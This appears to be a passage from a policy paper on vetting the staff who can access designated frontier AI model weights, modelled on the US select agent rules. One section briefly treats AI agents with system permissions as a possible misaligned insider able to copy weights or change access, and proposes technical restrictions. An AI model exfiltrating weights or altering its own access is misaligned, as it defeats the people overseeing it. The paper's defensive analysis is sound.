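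A workable system would probably combine these methods. Developers would have to protect a model from the start of training if its training compute would exceed a public threshold. Officials would then use independent tests, some of them classified, to decide whether the model should remain controlled. If so, the government would publish its name or at least notify everyone who held the weights. Notice is especially important if the law carries criminal penalties, because it would be unfair to imprison people for possessing weights they couldn't have known were controlled. Officials could also designate a model trained with less compute if tests showed that it was dangerous.

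### Altered and incomplete copies

Developers rarely keep just one version of a model. They save copies, called checkpoints, during training. They fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular purpose) and compress it by storing its weights less precisely. They also distil it by training a new and usually smaller model on its outputs.

The select agent rules cover altered and incomplete pathogens. A genetically modified agent stays on the list, and genetic material from a listed virus counts if it can produce an infectious virus. A laboratory that claims to have killed an agent must normally confirm this with a test. The table applies the same reasoning to weights.

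| Version of a designated model | Closest pathogen rule | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Genetically modified agents stay listed | Control it unless the developer wins an exclusion |
| Compressed | Same rule | Control it unless tests show that it has lost the dangerous capability |
| Partial copy | Genetic material counts if it can produce an infectious virus | Control it if someone could run it or rebuild the model from it |
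| Distilled | No close equivalent | Test it as a new model |
| Early checkpoint | No close equivalent | Control it from the start of any training run above the compute threshold |

Compressed copies deserve particular attention because they are easier to steal. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the file size by three quarters, often with only a small loss of capability.

Distilled models are harder to classify. They contain none of the original model's weights, so a rule about copies would not cover them, and training one may take too little compute to reach the threshold. The select agent list suggests classifying them by their dangerous properties, whatever the source of those properties. For example, the list includes the virus that causes COVID-19 only if someone has deliberately altered it to carry the original SARS virus's virulence factors. A distilled model should likewise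 be controlled if tests show that it has acquired the capability for which the larger model is controlled.

Even if an unfinished checkpoint is harmless, a thief who steals it 90 percent of the way through training has to pay for only the last 10 percent. The checkpoint may also lack the refusals that the developer adds near the end. Controls should therefore start when the training run starts. If the finished model turns out not to be dangerous, the government can lift the controls on it and all its checkpoints together.

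### When an open-weight model catches up

Suppose the government designates a model in January because it can break into well-defended computer networks. In April a foreign company publishes the weights of a model that can do the same. Anyone can now download the foreign model, so a criminal has little reason to bribe one of the first developer's engineers for that capability. An American rule could not have prevented the foreign release. As NTIA observed, the risks persist if other countries don't restrict weights too.

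An American company could also release an open-weight model that matches the controlled one. The White House's voluntary review reportedly exempts open-weight models made in the United States (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). A weight-security law with the same exemption would require vetting for engineers at one company while letting another publish an equally dangerous model. If Congress instead banned publishing designated weights, it should expect a court challenge, because some lawyers argue that the First Amendment protects their publication.

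The 2010 panel treated an animal disease's presence in the United States as a reason to take it off the list, but did not do the same for human diseases. Plague is in Tier 1 even though wild rodents carry it in the western states. Controlling plague still makes sense because collecting a dangerous strain from the wild and growing it takes skill. Downloading an open-weight model takes almost no skill, so the case for ending control of a model's weights is much stronger once a true open-weight match appears.

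Officials would first have to confirm the match by running the same tests on both models, because similar scores on general benchmarks would not be enough. RUSI reports that some open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed models on cyber benchmarks, but that closed models are still better at the most sophisticated exploitation work.

How long a designation would usually last depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that lag at about three months on average. The estimate is a year old, and it measures general ability, so the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be much longer. RUSI doubts the evidence behind the commonly cited lag of a few months.

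Even three months of protection could be worth the cost. Someone who steals the weights on the day of release gets the capability immediately, before most defenders can fix the flaws it can exploit. The June executive order asks developers for up to 30 days of early government access, which suggests that officials think even one month is useful. Spending on vetting would also remain useful after a designation ended, because an engineer approved for one model could work on its successor without a new check. The company would mainly be paying to protect its lead rather than any particular model. If the lag fell to a few weeks, though, preventing misuse would no longer justify the system, and supporters would need another reason for it, such as protecting trade secrets from foreign competitors.

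A review every two years would be far too slow. If open-weight models lag by three months, a model designated just after one review would stay controlled for 21 months after an open-weight model matched it. If they lag by a year, it would stay controlled for 12 months too long. The last select agent review took more than four years from first notice to final rule, which is longer than most models remain near the frontier.

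The select agent program's exclusion process would be a better template, because it lets officials exempt a strain without rewriting the regulations. Congress could put the criteria in law and let an agency add or remove models by written notice. Each designation could expire after six months unless the agency renewed it, and a developer could request an earlier review whenever an open-weight model appeared to match its own. The agency should still require proof that the two models match, because lifting controls by mistake could let someone steal or publish weights that nobody can recall.

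## Defining access to weights

Once the government designates a model, the developer has to work out whom the vetting rule covers. The select agent rules define access by what a person could do, so someone who has never touched the agent may still need approval.

### The ability to gain possession

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, people have access to a select agent if they possess it or have "the ability to gain possession" of it. Possession includes being able to carry, use or manipulate the agent. The CDC added this definition in 2005 after commenters complained that the word "access" was unclear. The definition was still in force in August 2026.

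The most important part of the definition is the ability to gain possession. A technician with a key to the freezer has access even if he never opens it, and CDC requires him to be approved even if the laboratory only stores agents. If the definition covered only possession, a laboratory could vet the few scientists who handle a pathogen and ignore everyone else who could take it.

The laboratory decides who meets the definition, and some of those people will be support staff. On the FBI's form, applicants choose the role that best describes their job, and the choices include IT, janitorial, maintenance and shipping.

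### Visitors, cleaners and keyholders

Someone can be in the same room as a select agent without having access to it. For example, a new employee still waiting for approval may watch a colleague check on infected animals, as long as an approved person escorts the employee the whole time.

The escort must be able to stop the visitor from taking anything. The Federal Select Agent Program advises escorts to do no other work while escorting and to act as a physical barrier between the visitor and the agent. According to the program's *FAQ* on security, a camera can't replace an escort because it can't prevent access by itself. The program's own inspectors also need an escort.

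For cleaners and repair workers, whether employees or contractors, a laboratory has four options:

- Use only approved people.
- Have an approved person escort them.
- Add another lock or an alarm, beyond the ordinary lock on the freezer.
- Move the agents to a different registered area.

In an emergency, firefighters and paramedics may enter without an escort if there is no time to arrange one. The laboratory should record who went in and account for its agents as soon as it can afterwards.

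Even a restricted person, whom the law bars from access to select agents, may sometimes enter a room that contains them. For such a visit, the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* on security risk assessments requires the Responsible Official to weigh the risk and agree to the visit, the laboratory to lock the agents away or remove them, and an approved person to watch the visitor continuously.

The Federal Select Agent Program's rulings on computer staff are the closest to an AI developer's situation. IT workers need approval if their work gives them access to an agent, "direct or otherwise". Someone who can look up records in the laboratory's database doesn't need approval unless they could use the database to get to the agents. An administrator who could issue himself a key card for the freezer room would presumably need approval. The program's *Information Systems Security Controls Guidance*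 (2017) includes general background checks on IT staff only as an item on an optional checklist.

Who has access can also change during the day. If a laboratory keeps a Tier 1 agent in a locked freezer inside a shared room, only the people who can open the freezer need a suitability assessment. When a scientist takes the agent out, everyone with access to the room needs one. A model that serves customers around the clock is like an agent that is always out of the freezer, because the machines running it must have the weights ready to use.

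### How the records depend on the definition

Besides keeping the entry log and the list of approved people, laboratories must record who took each agent out of long-term storage, who returned it and when. If a vial disappears, investigators can start with these records but may miss the thief if the laboratory overlooked someone who had a key.

A laboratory must audit the affected inventory when it moves a collection, when a lead scientist arrives or leaves, and after any theft or loss. When people lose access, the laboratory should take back their keys and disable their passwords. The program also recommends reviewing the inventory and access records of some people whose approval it has denied or revoked, depending on their role and whether anyone noticed suspicious activity.

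Under the eCFR, CDC or APHIS must normally authorise each transfer between laboratories in advance, and both laboratories must usually be registered for that agent. An approved person packs the shipment and another approved person receives it. The recipient must report its arrival within two business days, or report immediately if it is more than 48 hours late. The authorisation expires after 30 days, or sooner if the facts behind it change.

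A Federal Select Agent Program fact sheet defines theft as the unauthorised removal of an agent and loss as a failure to account for one. The laboratory must immediately report any theft or loss to the program and to law enforcement, even if it later recovers the material. It then has seven days to submit a full written report.

According to a Federal Select Agent Program presentation, the program received 679 reports of releases and losses from 2017 to 2019, and far more were releases. One likely reason is that people usually notice a spilled culture at once but may not notice a missing vial until the next audit.

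### Where the definition strains for weights

The select agent rules' definitions of theft and loss don't work well for weights, because copying removes nothing and leaves every known copy accounted for. A rule for weights should define theft as making or sending an unauthorised copy. It could define loss as being unable to show where a known copy went, such as when a contractor takes a storage drive from a data centre to destroy it and nobody can prove that it was destroyed.

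When reporting a loss, a laboratory estimates how much of an agent is missing and when it disappeared, whereas a developer would have to estimate how much of the weight file someone read, where the data went and whether the recipient could run the model. The developer should report an unexplained transfer of a large part of the weights immediately, without waiting for proof that a complete copy got out.

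A developer may run a popular model on thousands of machines, adding and removing copies as demand changes. If the government had to approve each copy in advance, the service would stop working. It would make more sense to approve the systems that may hold the weights and let the developer copy freely among them, with an automatic record of each copy. The pathogen rules are similar for transfers within a single laboratory, which require chain-of-custody documents but no advance government approval. Sending the weights to any other system would need permission first.

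Permissions are the hardest part to translate to model weights. A developer's list of people who can open the weights file may contain 20 names, but an administrator who isn't on the list may be able to add himself, copy the file and remove his name. Someone else may control the software that checks the list. People in either position have the ability to gain possession, so an accurate access list has to include them.

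Taken too far, though, this reasoning would cover any skilled programmer who might find a flaw in the company's security. The select agent program draws a similar line for buildings. It requires Tier 1 laboratories to put alarms on areas that "reasonably afford access" to a registered space, and says an entrance generally does so if a person can get through without breaking anything. A rule for weights could treat people as having access if they can reach the weights with permissions they have or can give themselves, and leave break-ins to the company's technical defences.

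### A ladder of access

The table lists seven kinds of access to a designated model, ordered from least to most control over the weights, and applies two tests to each. The literal test uses the pathogen definition of access as written. The narrow test is whether the person, acting alone, could produce a usable copy outside the controlled system.

| Kind of access | Example job | Literal test | Narrow test |
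|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the released model | Customer support worker | Covered if running the model counts as "use" | Not covered |
| Querying an unreleased version with fewer safeguards | Tester who checks for help with biological weapons | Covered if running the model counts as "use" | Not covered |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Engineer who adapts the model for a client | Covered, because fine-tuning manipulates the weights | Not covered if the new version stays on the developer's machines |
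| Running code beside the weights | Engineer who makes the model run faster | Covered | Covered unless technical limits would stop the code from sending out a copy |
| Reading the file | Researcher who studies the model's inner workings | Covered | Covered unless the researcher can read it only inside a system that blocks copying |
| Moving the file | Engineer who installs the model in a new data centre | Covered | Covered if the engineer can choose the destination |
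| Controlling keys or permissions | Administrator of the company's login system | Covered | Covered if the administrator can grant access without anyone else's approval |

The pathogen rules treat use as a form of possession, which works because nobody can use anthrax bacteria without having them. But millions of people use AI models over the internet without holding the weights. If "use" were read literally to include sending a question to a model, every customer would need an FBI check. To avoid this, Congress would have to say that running a model through an interface does not count as possessing its weights.

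Even with that exception, the literal test would probably cover much of a developer's technical staff. Many engineers can run code on the machines that hold the weights, and the software that runs a model has to read those weights. Vetting all these engineers would be slow and expensive, but it would spare the company from having to prove that its technical controls work before deciding whom to check.

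The narrow test covers far fewer people and gives companies a reason to improve their security. RAND found that most uses of weights don't require unrestricted read access to the whole file, and suggested interfaces that resist copying. Under the narrow test, a company could move researchers onto such an interface and no longer need to vet them. Under the literal test, they would probably still need vetting because they could manipulate the weights, so the company wouldn't save anything on vetting by making the weights harder to steal.

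Several words in the narrow test need careful definition, however, especially "alone". If two administrators must approve every export of the weights, neither can steal a copy alone, so the test would not require vetting either of them. A foreign intelligence service could then recruit both, or recruit one who tricks the other into approving what looks like a routine request. The rule should also cover anyone whose approval counts towards releasing a copy.

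Any compressed or partial copy that counts as controlled should also count as "usable." An encrypted copy would not count as usable unless the person could also get the key. The test should ignore the person's technical skill, because an outsider could give an unskilled employee a program that does the copying.

The narrow test also misses people who could do harm without taking the weights. A tester with an unreleased model that answers every question could use it to plan an attack, and an engineer who can switch off safeguards could make a model dangerous for everyone who uses it. Just Security proposes matching the depth of vetting to the harm a person's access could cause. Most foreign employees would need only basic checks of their immigration status and of government watchlists. Those who query unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would face a closer review of their foreign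 contacts. The strictest vetting would apply to the few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards.

That proposal is about foreign employees, but the same levels would make sense for Americans. The best rule would probably combine these levels with the narrow test. Anyone who could take a copy of a designated model, help approve a copy, or disable the model's safeguards would need full vetting. People who only query dangerous unreleased versions would get a lighter check, and the company would log their queries and the model's answers. A log, like a laboratory's camera, can reveal misuse but can't stop it, so the company should still limit what these people can make the model do.

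### People outside the company

Many developers run their models on a cloud provider's computers. If the provider's administrators can read the weights or get the keys that decrypt them, they have as much access as the developer's own staff. The pathogen rules would not let a laboratory send plague bacteria to an unregistered company for storage. A cloud provider that holds usable weights should likewise register and submit its administrators for vetting. A provider that holds only an encrypted backup and cannot get the key is more like a courier with a sealed package, and registering it would add little.

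Chip maintenance staff are easier to deal with, because the four options for laboratory cleaners also work in a data centre. The operator can use vetted technicians, escort unvetted ones, add technical locks or move the weights elsewhere before the work starts. Moving them is often simplest, since the developer can transfer the model to another machine and erase the first one. A storage drive needs more care than a chip because it keeps its data when the power is off. When laboratories destroy agents, an approved person must guard the material until the autoclave, the machine that sterilises it, reaches effective operating conditions. A vetted person should likewise stay with a drive until someone has wiped or destroyed it.

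Other contractors should follow the same rules as employees with the same permissions. A contractor who rates the model's answers needs no vetting under the narrow test, while one who repairs the company's login system might need the full check. If the developer has to give an unvetted engineer emergency access during an outage, it could follow the rule for firefighters by logging everything the engineer does and checking for copies of the weights as soon as service is restored.

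Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, often for several developers. Most can work through an interface, so they need only the lighter check for people who query unreleased versions. An evaluator who needs the weights themselves should get full vetting, ideally just once. The pathogen rules let a scientist approved at one laboratory ask the government to share that status with another for a set period, and the first laboratory must tell the second immediately if it ends the scientist's access.

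### Access held by AI agents

AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools, now hold many of the same permissions as staff. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) notes that most government rules on insider risk refer to "a person" or to personnel, and so may not cover AI models with authorised access. The FBI cannot fingerprint an agent, and an employer cannot interview it to judge its character. An escort would not help much, because an agent can act faster than a person can follow. The rule should therefore require the developer either to assign each agent's access to a vetted person who answers for what it does, or to restrict the agent technically so that it cannot copy the weights or change who can copy them. The rule should also cover anyone who can instruct an agent with access, because an unvetted engineer could tell the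 agent to copy the weights.

### Who applies the test

A developer that classified its own staff would have an incentive to decide that few of them need vetting. Laboratories also classify their own staff, but an inspector can tell who has a key to a freezer much more easily than who could get a copy of a file. The rule should therefore presume that anyone who works on the systems that hold the weights has access, unless the developer can show otherwise.

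A developer could test whether a typical engineer's permissions allow access to the weights by giving an independent tester the same permissions and asking the tester to get a copy out. If the tester succeeds, everyone with those permissions needs vetting. Failure is weaker evidence, because a real thief might have more time or better tools. The developer would have to repeat the test after any major change to its systems, since a single new permission could give a whole team access to the weights.

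## Setting the grounds for disqualification

Once a developer knows which employees need vetting, Congress has to decide what would disqualify someone. The select agent rules automatically exclude people in nine categories and let officials refuse others on suspicion or for safety reasons.

### The nine automatic grounds

The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines a restricted person as anyone in one of nine categories. The table lists them in plain words, with details from the FBI's (2023) instructions to applicants and the number of people each category excluded in 2024.

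| Restricted person | How the FBI interprets the category | People in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | Includes formal charges by a prosecutor without a grand jury | 1 |
| Someone with a conviction for such a crime | The maximum possible sentence counts, even if the person received probation; pardoned and expunged convictions don't count | 6 |
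| A fugitive from justice | The person must have left a state to avoid prosecution or testimony | 0 |
| An unlawful user of a controlled substance | Evidence of use within the past year can be enough | 3 |
| A foreigner unlawfully in the United States | Includes people who overstayed a visa or broke its terms | 7 |
| Someone whom a court or similar authority has committed to a mental institution, or found dangerous or incompetent because of a mental condition | Voluntary admission doesn't count | 1 |
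| A national of a state sponsor of terrorism who lacks US permanent residence, or anyone who acts for such a government | The second part applies to Americans too | 0 |
| Someone with a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces | Lesser discharges, such as for bad conduct, don't count | 0 |
| A member of a terrorist organisation, or anyone who acts for one | Includes groups that the government hasn't formally designated | 0 |

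Seven of the nine grounds for disqualification closely match the federal list of people who may not own guns. The other two concern state sponsors of terrorism and terrorist organisations. The gun list was a reasonable starting point in October 2001, when the main fear was that someone would use anthrax to kill people, but Congress did not design it to find spies.

### Grounds that leave room for judgement

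The 2002 Act added three grounds that require only a federal agency's reasonable suspicion: terrorism offences, knowing involvement with a violent organisation, and being an agent of a foreign power. Under the U.S. Code, the health secretary consults the Attorney General in these cases and decides whether to limit or deny access. An AI statute would also need a national security equivalent of the broader public health and safety ground in the Code of Federal Regulations.

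The division between automatic and discretionary grounds has an odd result for espionage. Someone who works for Cuban intelligence is automatically a restricted person because Cuba is on the list of state sponsors of terrorism, but officials can choose whether to refuse someone who works for Chinese intelligence.

Discretion does have advantages when officials have only a suspicion. They can limit access instead of refusing it, for example by letting an engineer query a model but not copy its weights. They may also want to avoid alerting a suspect while investigators gather evidence, but a suspect who still has access to the weights could copy them in the meantime. A good compromise would be to move the suspect to work that doesn't involve the weights and give a routine reason for the change.

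The ground for foreign agents is also narrower than it sounds. It uses a definition from surveillance law, under which an American generally has to be knowingly involved in something like secret intelligence gathering. An engineer whose parents live under a hostile government isn't an agent of that government, even if it could pressure the engineer through them. The ground also works only if some agency already has reason to be suspicious, so a newly recruited spy with a clean record would pass.

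### How a refused person seeks review

A person who is refused access can appeal in writing within 180 days and must state the factual basis for the appeal. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, the person remains restricted while the appeal is pending. Anyone can write to the FBI for a copy of their own records. The Code of Federal Regulations sets no deadline for the secretary to decide the appeal. The secretary's decision is final within the agency, and the person can then go to court.

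Appeals work best for mistakes in public records. If the FBI found a conviction but missed the pardon, the applicant can send in the pardon. They work much worse for someone refused on suspicion, who may have to rebut evidence that the government keeps secret. The four failed appeals in 2024 are too few to show whether the reviews are fair. Most of the automatic categories are matters of record, so there may have been little to dispute.

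An AI statute should set a deadline for deciding appeals, perhaps 60 days, because an engineer who can't work on the company's main product may lose the job before an open-ended appeal finishes. It could also let a lawyer with a security clearance examine secret evidence on the person's behalf, as special advocates do in some British cases.

### What the denial rate measures

The Federal Select Agent Program reported 18 restricted people and 4,210 approvals for 2024, a denial rate of about 0.4 percent. The number restricted was between 10 and 30 in each of the previous nine years. The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) lists 500 restricted people in 88,536 assessments since the checks began, or just under 0.6 percent.

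The rate does not show either that the checks accomplish very little or that nearly everyone who works with pathogens is trustworthy.

The denial rate doesn't measure deterrence because it leaves out everyone who never applied. The disqualifiers are public, so a scientist with a serious conviction has little reason to apply, and a laboratory has little reason to put that scientist forward. If the checks deterred everyone in the nine disqualifying categories, the denial rate would be zero.

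It also doesn't measure missed threats. A person with a clean record who plans to steal anthrax counts as an approval, just like an honest colleague. Estimating how many threats the checks miss would require finding out what approved people went on to do, and a successful thief might never be caught.

The figure has problems even as a count of refusals. Approvals include renewals for people who have already passed, and some people receive approval at more than one institution. The 18 covers only the automatic categories, so it doesn't show how often officials refused someone suspected of working for a foreign power, the ground that matters most for weights. Some of the seven people restricted for unlawful presence may have sent in the form before they reached the United States, since the FBI records such applicants as unlawfully present.

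### Whom the list would exclude from an AI company

A frontier developer that adopted the list unchanged would probably have a higher denial rate than the laboratories do, and many of the people denied would have no apparent connection to espionage.

Rules on immigration status and location could keep some of a developer's staff from getting access to its weights. The FBI tells applicants that a work permit alone isn't enough, because it gives them the right to work but not legal status. A researcher whose visa has run out while a green card application is pending might therefore be able to work for the developer but not get access to its weights. Applicants must also be physically in the United States, so the FBI couldn't approve someone who works in a developer's London office. A weights statute would need another way to vet staff abroad, such as an agreement with the British government.

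The conviction ground fits the threat poorly. A conviction for a basic federal hacking offence doesn't disqualify anyone, because the maximum sentence is one year in prison, but an unrelated felony conviction from 30 years ago does. The FBI also counts foreign convictions, which could exclude a Russian researcher convicted in Russia for criticising the war in Ukraine. The FBI's reading may be open to challenge, because in 2005 the Supreme Court interpreted the same phrase in the gun law, "convicted in any court", to mean only American courts. A weights statute should count any conviction for computer intrusion or theft of trade secrets, however minor, and let officials disregard political convictions abroad.

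#### Drug use

The drug ground could exclude far more people. The FBI's 2024 overview warns that marijuana use within the past year can make someone a restricted person, even in states such as California where recreational use is legal. If one in ten of a developer's 1,000 engineers had used marijuana in the past year, this ground would exclude 100 people, more than five times as many as the whole select agent program restricted in 2024.

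The case for asking about drugs is reasonable. An addicted employee may have debts or a dealer who could apply pressure, and someone who works with live plague bacteria while impaired could infect colleagues. But model weights carry no risk of infection, and occasional marijuana use is weak evidence that a person is vulnerable to blackmail, especially where state law allows it.

Asking applicants about drug use may even create material for blackmail. The FBI can find arrests and convictions, but it usually has to rely on the applicant's own answer about private drug use. An engineer who admits to using marijuana loses access, while one who lies probably keeps it but has committed a felony that a foreign intelligence officer could threaten to expose.

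#### Mental health

The mental-health ground doesn't cover therapy, medication or voluntary hospital stays. It does cover commitment for drug addiction, and it has no time limit. Someone whom a court committed at 19 during a suicidal crisis could still be a restricted person at 45, after decades of good health. The FBI also searches mental health records from the Defense and Veterans Affairs departments, so it may be more likely to find a veteran's history than a civilian's.

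An old commitment to a mental institution is very weak evidence that someone would sell weights to a foreign government. Making it an automatic bar could also lead an employee in a crisis to avoid treatment for fear of losing access, even though voluntary treatment isn't disqualifying under the rule. It would be better to remove drug use and mental health from the list of automatic bars. The company could consider current problems in its suitability assessment, where it can weigh recovery and the person's job duties.

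### Which nationalities the list covers

The nationality bar now covers only three countries. The State Department removed Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism on 24 August 2026, leaving Cuba, Iran and North Korea, according to Anadolu's *What Syria's removal from US terrorism list means* (2026). Chinese and Russian nationals are therefore eligible for access to select agents if they are lawfully in the United States and no other ground applies.

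The removal of Syria shows how poorly this list would work for weights. *US rescinds Syria's State Sponsor of Terrorism designation* (Steptoe, 2026) explains that the department acted under two of the statutes that the select agent law cites. A Syrian scientist on a work visa was thus ineligible on 23 August and eligible the next day, although nothing about the scientist had changed. The list serves other purposes. *US removes Syria's designation as State Sponsor of Terrorism list* (Jackson and Pitas, 2026) describes its effects as restrictions on foreign assistance, defence exports and certain financial transactions.

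For AI developers, the bar would probably affect Iranians most, since few Cubans or North Koreans work in American AI. It would exclude an Iranian researcher who had fled the government, unless they had a green card. It would have no effect on recruitment by China, which has leading cyber agencies and competes directly with American developers.

A broader bar could affect much of the field, given the 2023 estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Just Security also cites figures from MacroPolo, which tracks AI talent worldwide. Among researchers who published at NeurIPS in 2024 and at other leading AI conferences, 38 percent had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. MacroPolo also found that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers work at American institutions.

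None of these figures measures citizenship, which a nationality bar would depend on. Some of these researchers have become American citizens or permanent residents, and an American with a degree from Oxford counts as foreign-educated. Developers don't publish figures for their own staff, so outsiders can't say how many people at a particular company would lose access if Congress barred Chinese nationals, but the number could easily be large.

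### Three ways to handle foreign ties

Congress could keep the existing list, bar nationals of rival states, or assess each person's foreign ties individually. The table shows how each option would treat four hypothetical employees. It assumes the nationality bar would cover China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and, like the select agent rule, exempt permanent residents.

| Employee | Existing list | Nationality bar | Individual assessment |
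|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a work visa whose parents are retired teachers | Eligible | Ineligible | Probably eligible |
| Chinese citizen with a green card and a brother in the Chinese military | Eligible | Eligible | Close review, perhaps limited access |
| Iranian citizen on a work visa who fled the government | Ineligible | Ineligible | Probably eligible |
| American who secretly takes money from a foreign government | Eligible unless an agency already suspects them | Eligible unless an agency already suspects them | Ineligible if the assessment finds the payments |

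#### Keeping the existing list

The best reason to keep the list is that its grounds are mostly objective. Applicants can usually tell in advance whether the law allows them access, and officials can't easily reject someone just because they dislike that person's background. The FBI already has analysts who can apply the list's categories, so these checks could start sooner than a new kind of assessment.

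But a predictable test isn't much use if its criteria are wrong. In the table, the list excludes the Iranian refugee and lets through the American who takes foreign money. Its only real protection against Chinese espionage is the discretionary ground, which depends on what intelligence agencies already know. The list would still be useful as a first screen, since people facing serious charges or involved in terrorism shouldn't have access to the weights.

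#### Barring nationals of rival states

Supporters of a nationality bar can argue that an individual background check can't find a threat that nobody has made yet. A researcher may be honest when interviewed but come under pressure a year later, when security officers visit the researcher's parents in Shanghai, and the American government can't recall the weights if the researcher gives in. Chinese law also requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. A bar has some precedent, since Just Security notes that American arms export rules have a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals.

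Political demand for scrutiny of foreign staff is growing. Mint reports that Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, has called information held by AI companies a national security concern. She argues that a spy could learn a lot from a company's research plans and partners without stealing a model. If she is right, barring foreigners from the weights would leave much of the problem unsolved, and barring them from the company would have far greater drawbacks.

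The argument about family pressure is serious, but that risk depends on where a person's relatives live, not on citizenship. A naturalised American with parents in Shanghai is just as exposed as a Chinese citizen with parents there, while a Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to California may be much less exposed. A bar that exempted permanent residents would miss many of the people its supporters worry about. For example, even if such a bar had included Saudi Arabia, it would not have covered the Saudi engineer arrested in October for allegedly planting a recorder at OpenAI, because he is a permanent resident. Rival intelligence services could also respond to a bar by recruiting more Americans.

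The harm from barring Chinese nationals depends on how many jobs the bar covers. If it applied only to the 20 or so people who can copy raw weights, a company could probably find other work for the Chinese nationals among them. Extending it to everyone who uses an unreleased model could push hundreds of researchers out of American companies. Some would take what they know to Chinese competitors, so a broad bar might help China more than the espionage it prevented would have.

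#### Assessing each person's ties

Individual assessment directly examines whether a person could be working for a foreign government or under pressure from one. American arms export rules already include a version of this. According to Just Security, nationality alone doesn't rule out access for certain transfers, and the organisation can instead screen employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and ongoing business or financial ties. If Congress applied a similar test to everyone who can copy weights, including Americans, that could catch the employee in the table who takes foreign money.

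However, a careless version could become a nationality bar in practice. Most Chinese researchers in California have family in China whom they call, and visit when they can, so they have both regular travel and continuing contact with Chinese nationals. An assessor afraid of approving a spy could refuse nearly all of them, and each refusal would look like an individual decision. Individual assessment would also be slower and less predictable than checking a list, and it would depend on how well the government can investigate foreign ties.

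Clear criteria would reduce this risk. Ordinary contact with relatives shouldn't be enough for a refusal. Assessors should look for more specific warning signs, such as hidden payments, undisclosed work for a foreign military, or a relative whose position gives a government unusual leverage. Before refusing someone, they should consider whether limiting the person's access would solve the problem. The government should publish refusal rates by nationality when the groups are large enough to protect privacy. If officials refused 60 percent of Chinese applicants and 2 percent of everyone else, Congress would have good reason to ask whether they were assessing applicants individually.

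Individual assessment is the best of the three for people who could copy the weights, help approve a copy or disable the model's safeguards. It is too expensive for everyone else, and a short list of automatic disqualifiers would be enough for most of those people. The list could keep serious pending charges, relevant convictions, fugitive status, unlawful presence and involvement in terrorism. It should leave out the nationality bar, because a researcher from Iran who needs full vetting would get the same assessment of foreign ties as one from Canada or the United States.

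## Choosing between an FBI records check and a clearance investigation

Neither the FBI check on laboratory staff nor a security clearance investigation would work without changes for a frontier developer that needs to assess an engineer's foreign ties. The FBI check collects very little about those ties. A clearance investigation collects much more, but clearances are for people who need classified information, and almost all of them must be American citizens.

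### What the FBI searches

A scientist who applies for access to select agents fills in a form that takes about an hour and a half, by the FBI's estimate, and supplies fingerprints, because people can change their names. Analysts run the fingerprints against the FBI's national identification system, Defense Department biometric records, immigration and terrorism records at the Department of Homeland Security, and Canadian police data. According to the FBI's 2024 overview, they also use the applicant's name and other personal details to search arrest warrants, the no-fly list, records of people barred from buying guns, police incident reports, court records and classified FBI databases that include ongoing federal investigations.

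The FBI's *Supporting Documentation 2018* (2018) named only five groups of records for the check: criminal histories, national crime alerts, the FBI's own indices, immigration databases and a Veterans Affairs database. The FBI has since added sources, but its analysts still look for the same statutory disqualifiers.

The 2024 list does not include credit reports. The form has no questions about debts, foreign travel or relatives, except that applicants born abroad must give their mother's maiden name. The consent section is much broader than the check, since it lets the Justice Department collect financial information and question people who know the applicant. But debt isn't a disqualifier, so if an analyst learned that a scientist owed a casino $200,000, the FBI couldn't report the scientist as a restricted person for that reason.

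To renew the three-year approval, the scientist submits a new form but usually no new fingerprints, because the FBI keeps the old ones. Between renewals, the identification system uses those fingerprints to notify the FBI automatically if police anywhere in the country arrest the scientist. Homeland Security also alerts the FBI when a foreign-born scientist's fingerprints turn up again in its own system.

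An arrest alone doesn't disqualify anyone, but it prompts analysts to watch for an indictment or conviction. CDC or APHIS can cancel an approval at any time because of new information. When the laboratory learns that a scientist has lost approval, the Federal Select Agent Program requires the Responsible Official to tell the scientist and cut off access immediately.

The FBI stops monitoring people once they leave the program. Doing the same for model weights would be a mistake, because a departing engineer could have kept a copy and might wait a year before selling it. An AI statute should let the FBI continue the alerts for as long as the weights the engineer worked with remain designated.

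### How a clearance investigation works

A federal agency must sponsor anyone who applies for a clearance, according to *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues. The applicant then completes a detailed questionnaire, usually the SF-86, which covers many topics, including relatives, foreign contacts and unpaid debts. The agency checks the applicant's credit, citizenship and criminal record, and may grant an interim clearance at this stage.

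Next, an investigator verifies the answers and collects further records. For many clearances, the investigator also interviews the applicant, references and others who know them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out more than 95 percent of federal background investigations. The investigator passes the file to an adjudicator, a trained official at the sponsoring agency, who decides the case.

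The adjudicator applies Security Executive Agent Directive 4, or SEAD 4, which sets the same standards for every agency. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026), in *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions*, list its 13 guidelines, which fall roughly into five groups:

- **Loyalty:** allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference
- **Money and outside work:** financial considerations and outside activities
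- **Conduct:** personal conduct, sexual behaviour and criminal conduct
- **Health and substances:** alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions
- **Care with information:** handling protected information and use of information technology

Clearance adjudicators weigh all the information about a person together, which the government calls the whole-person concept. They consider how serious a problem was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was, whether the person has changed and whether anyone could use it to pressure them. Under the select agent rules, a felony conviction at 19 makes someone a restricted person for life unless a pardon or expungement removes it, but a clearance adjudicator might excuse the same conviction after 20 years of good conduct.

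Judgement makes the results of a clearance investigation less predictable, though. An agency can add its own requirements, such as a polygraph, and Walsh and colleagues note that one agency may accept a risk that another rejects. If several agencies vetted AI staff, an engineer might pass at one developer and fail at its competitor, so a single agency should decide all cases.

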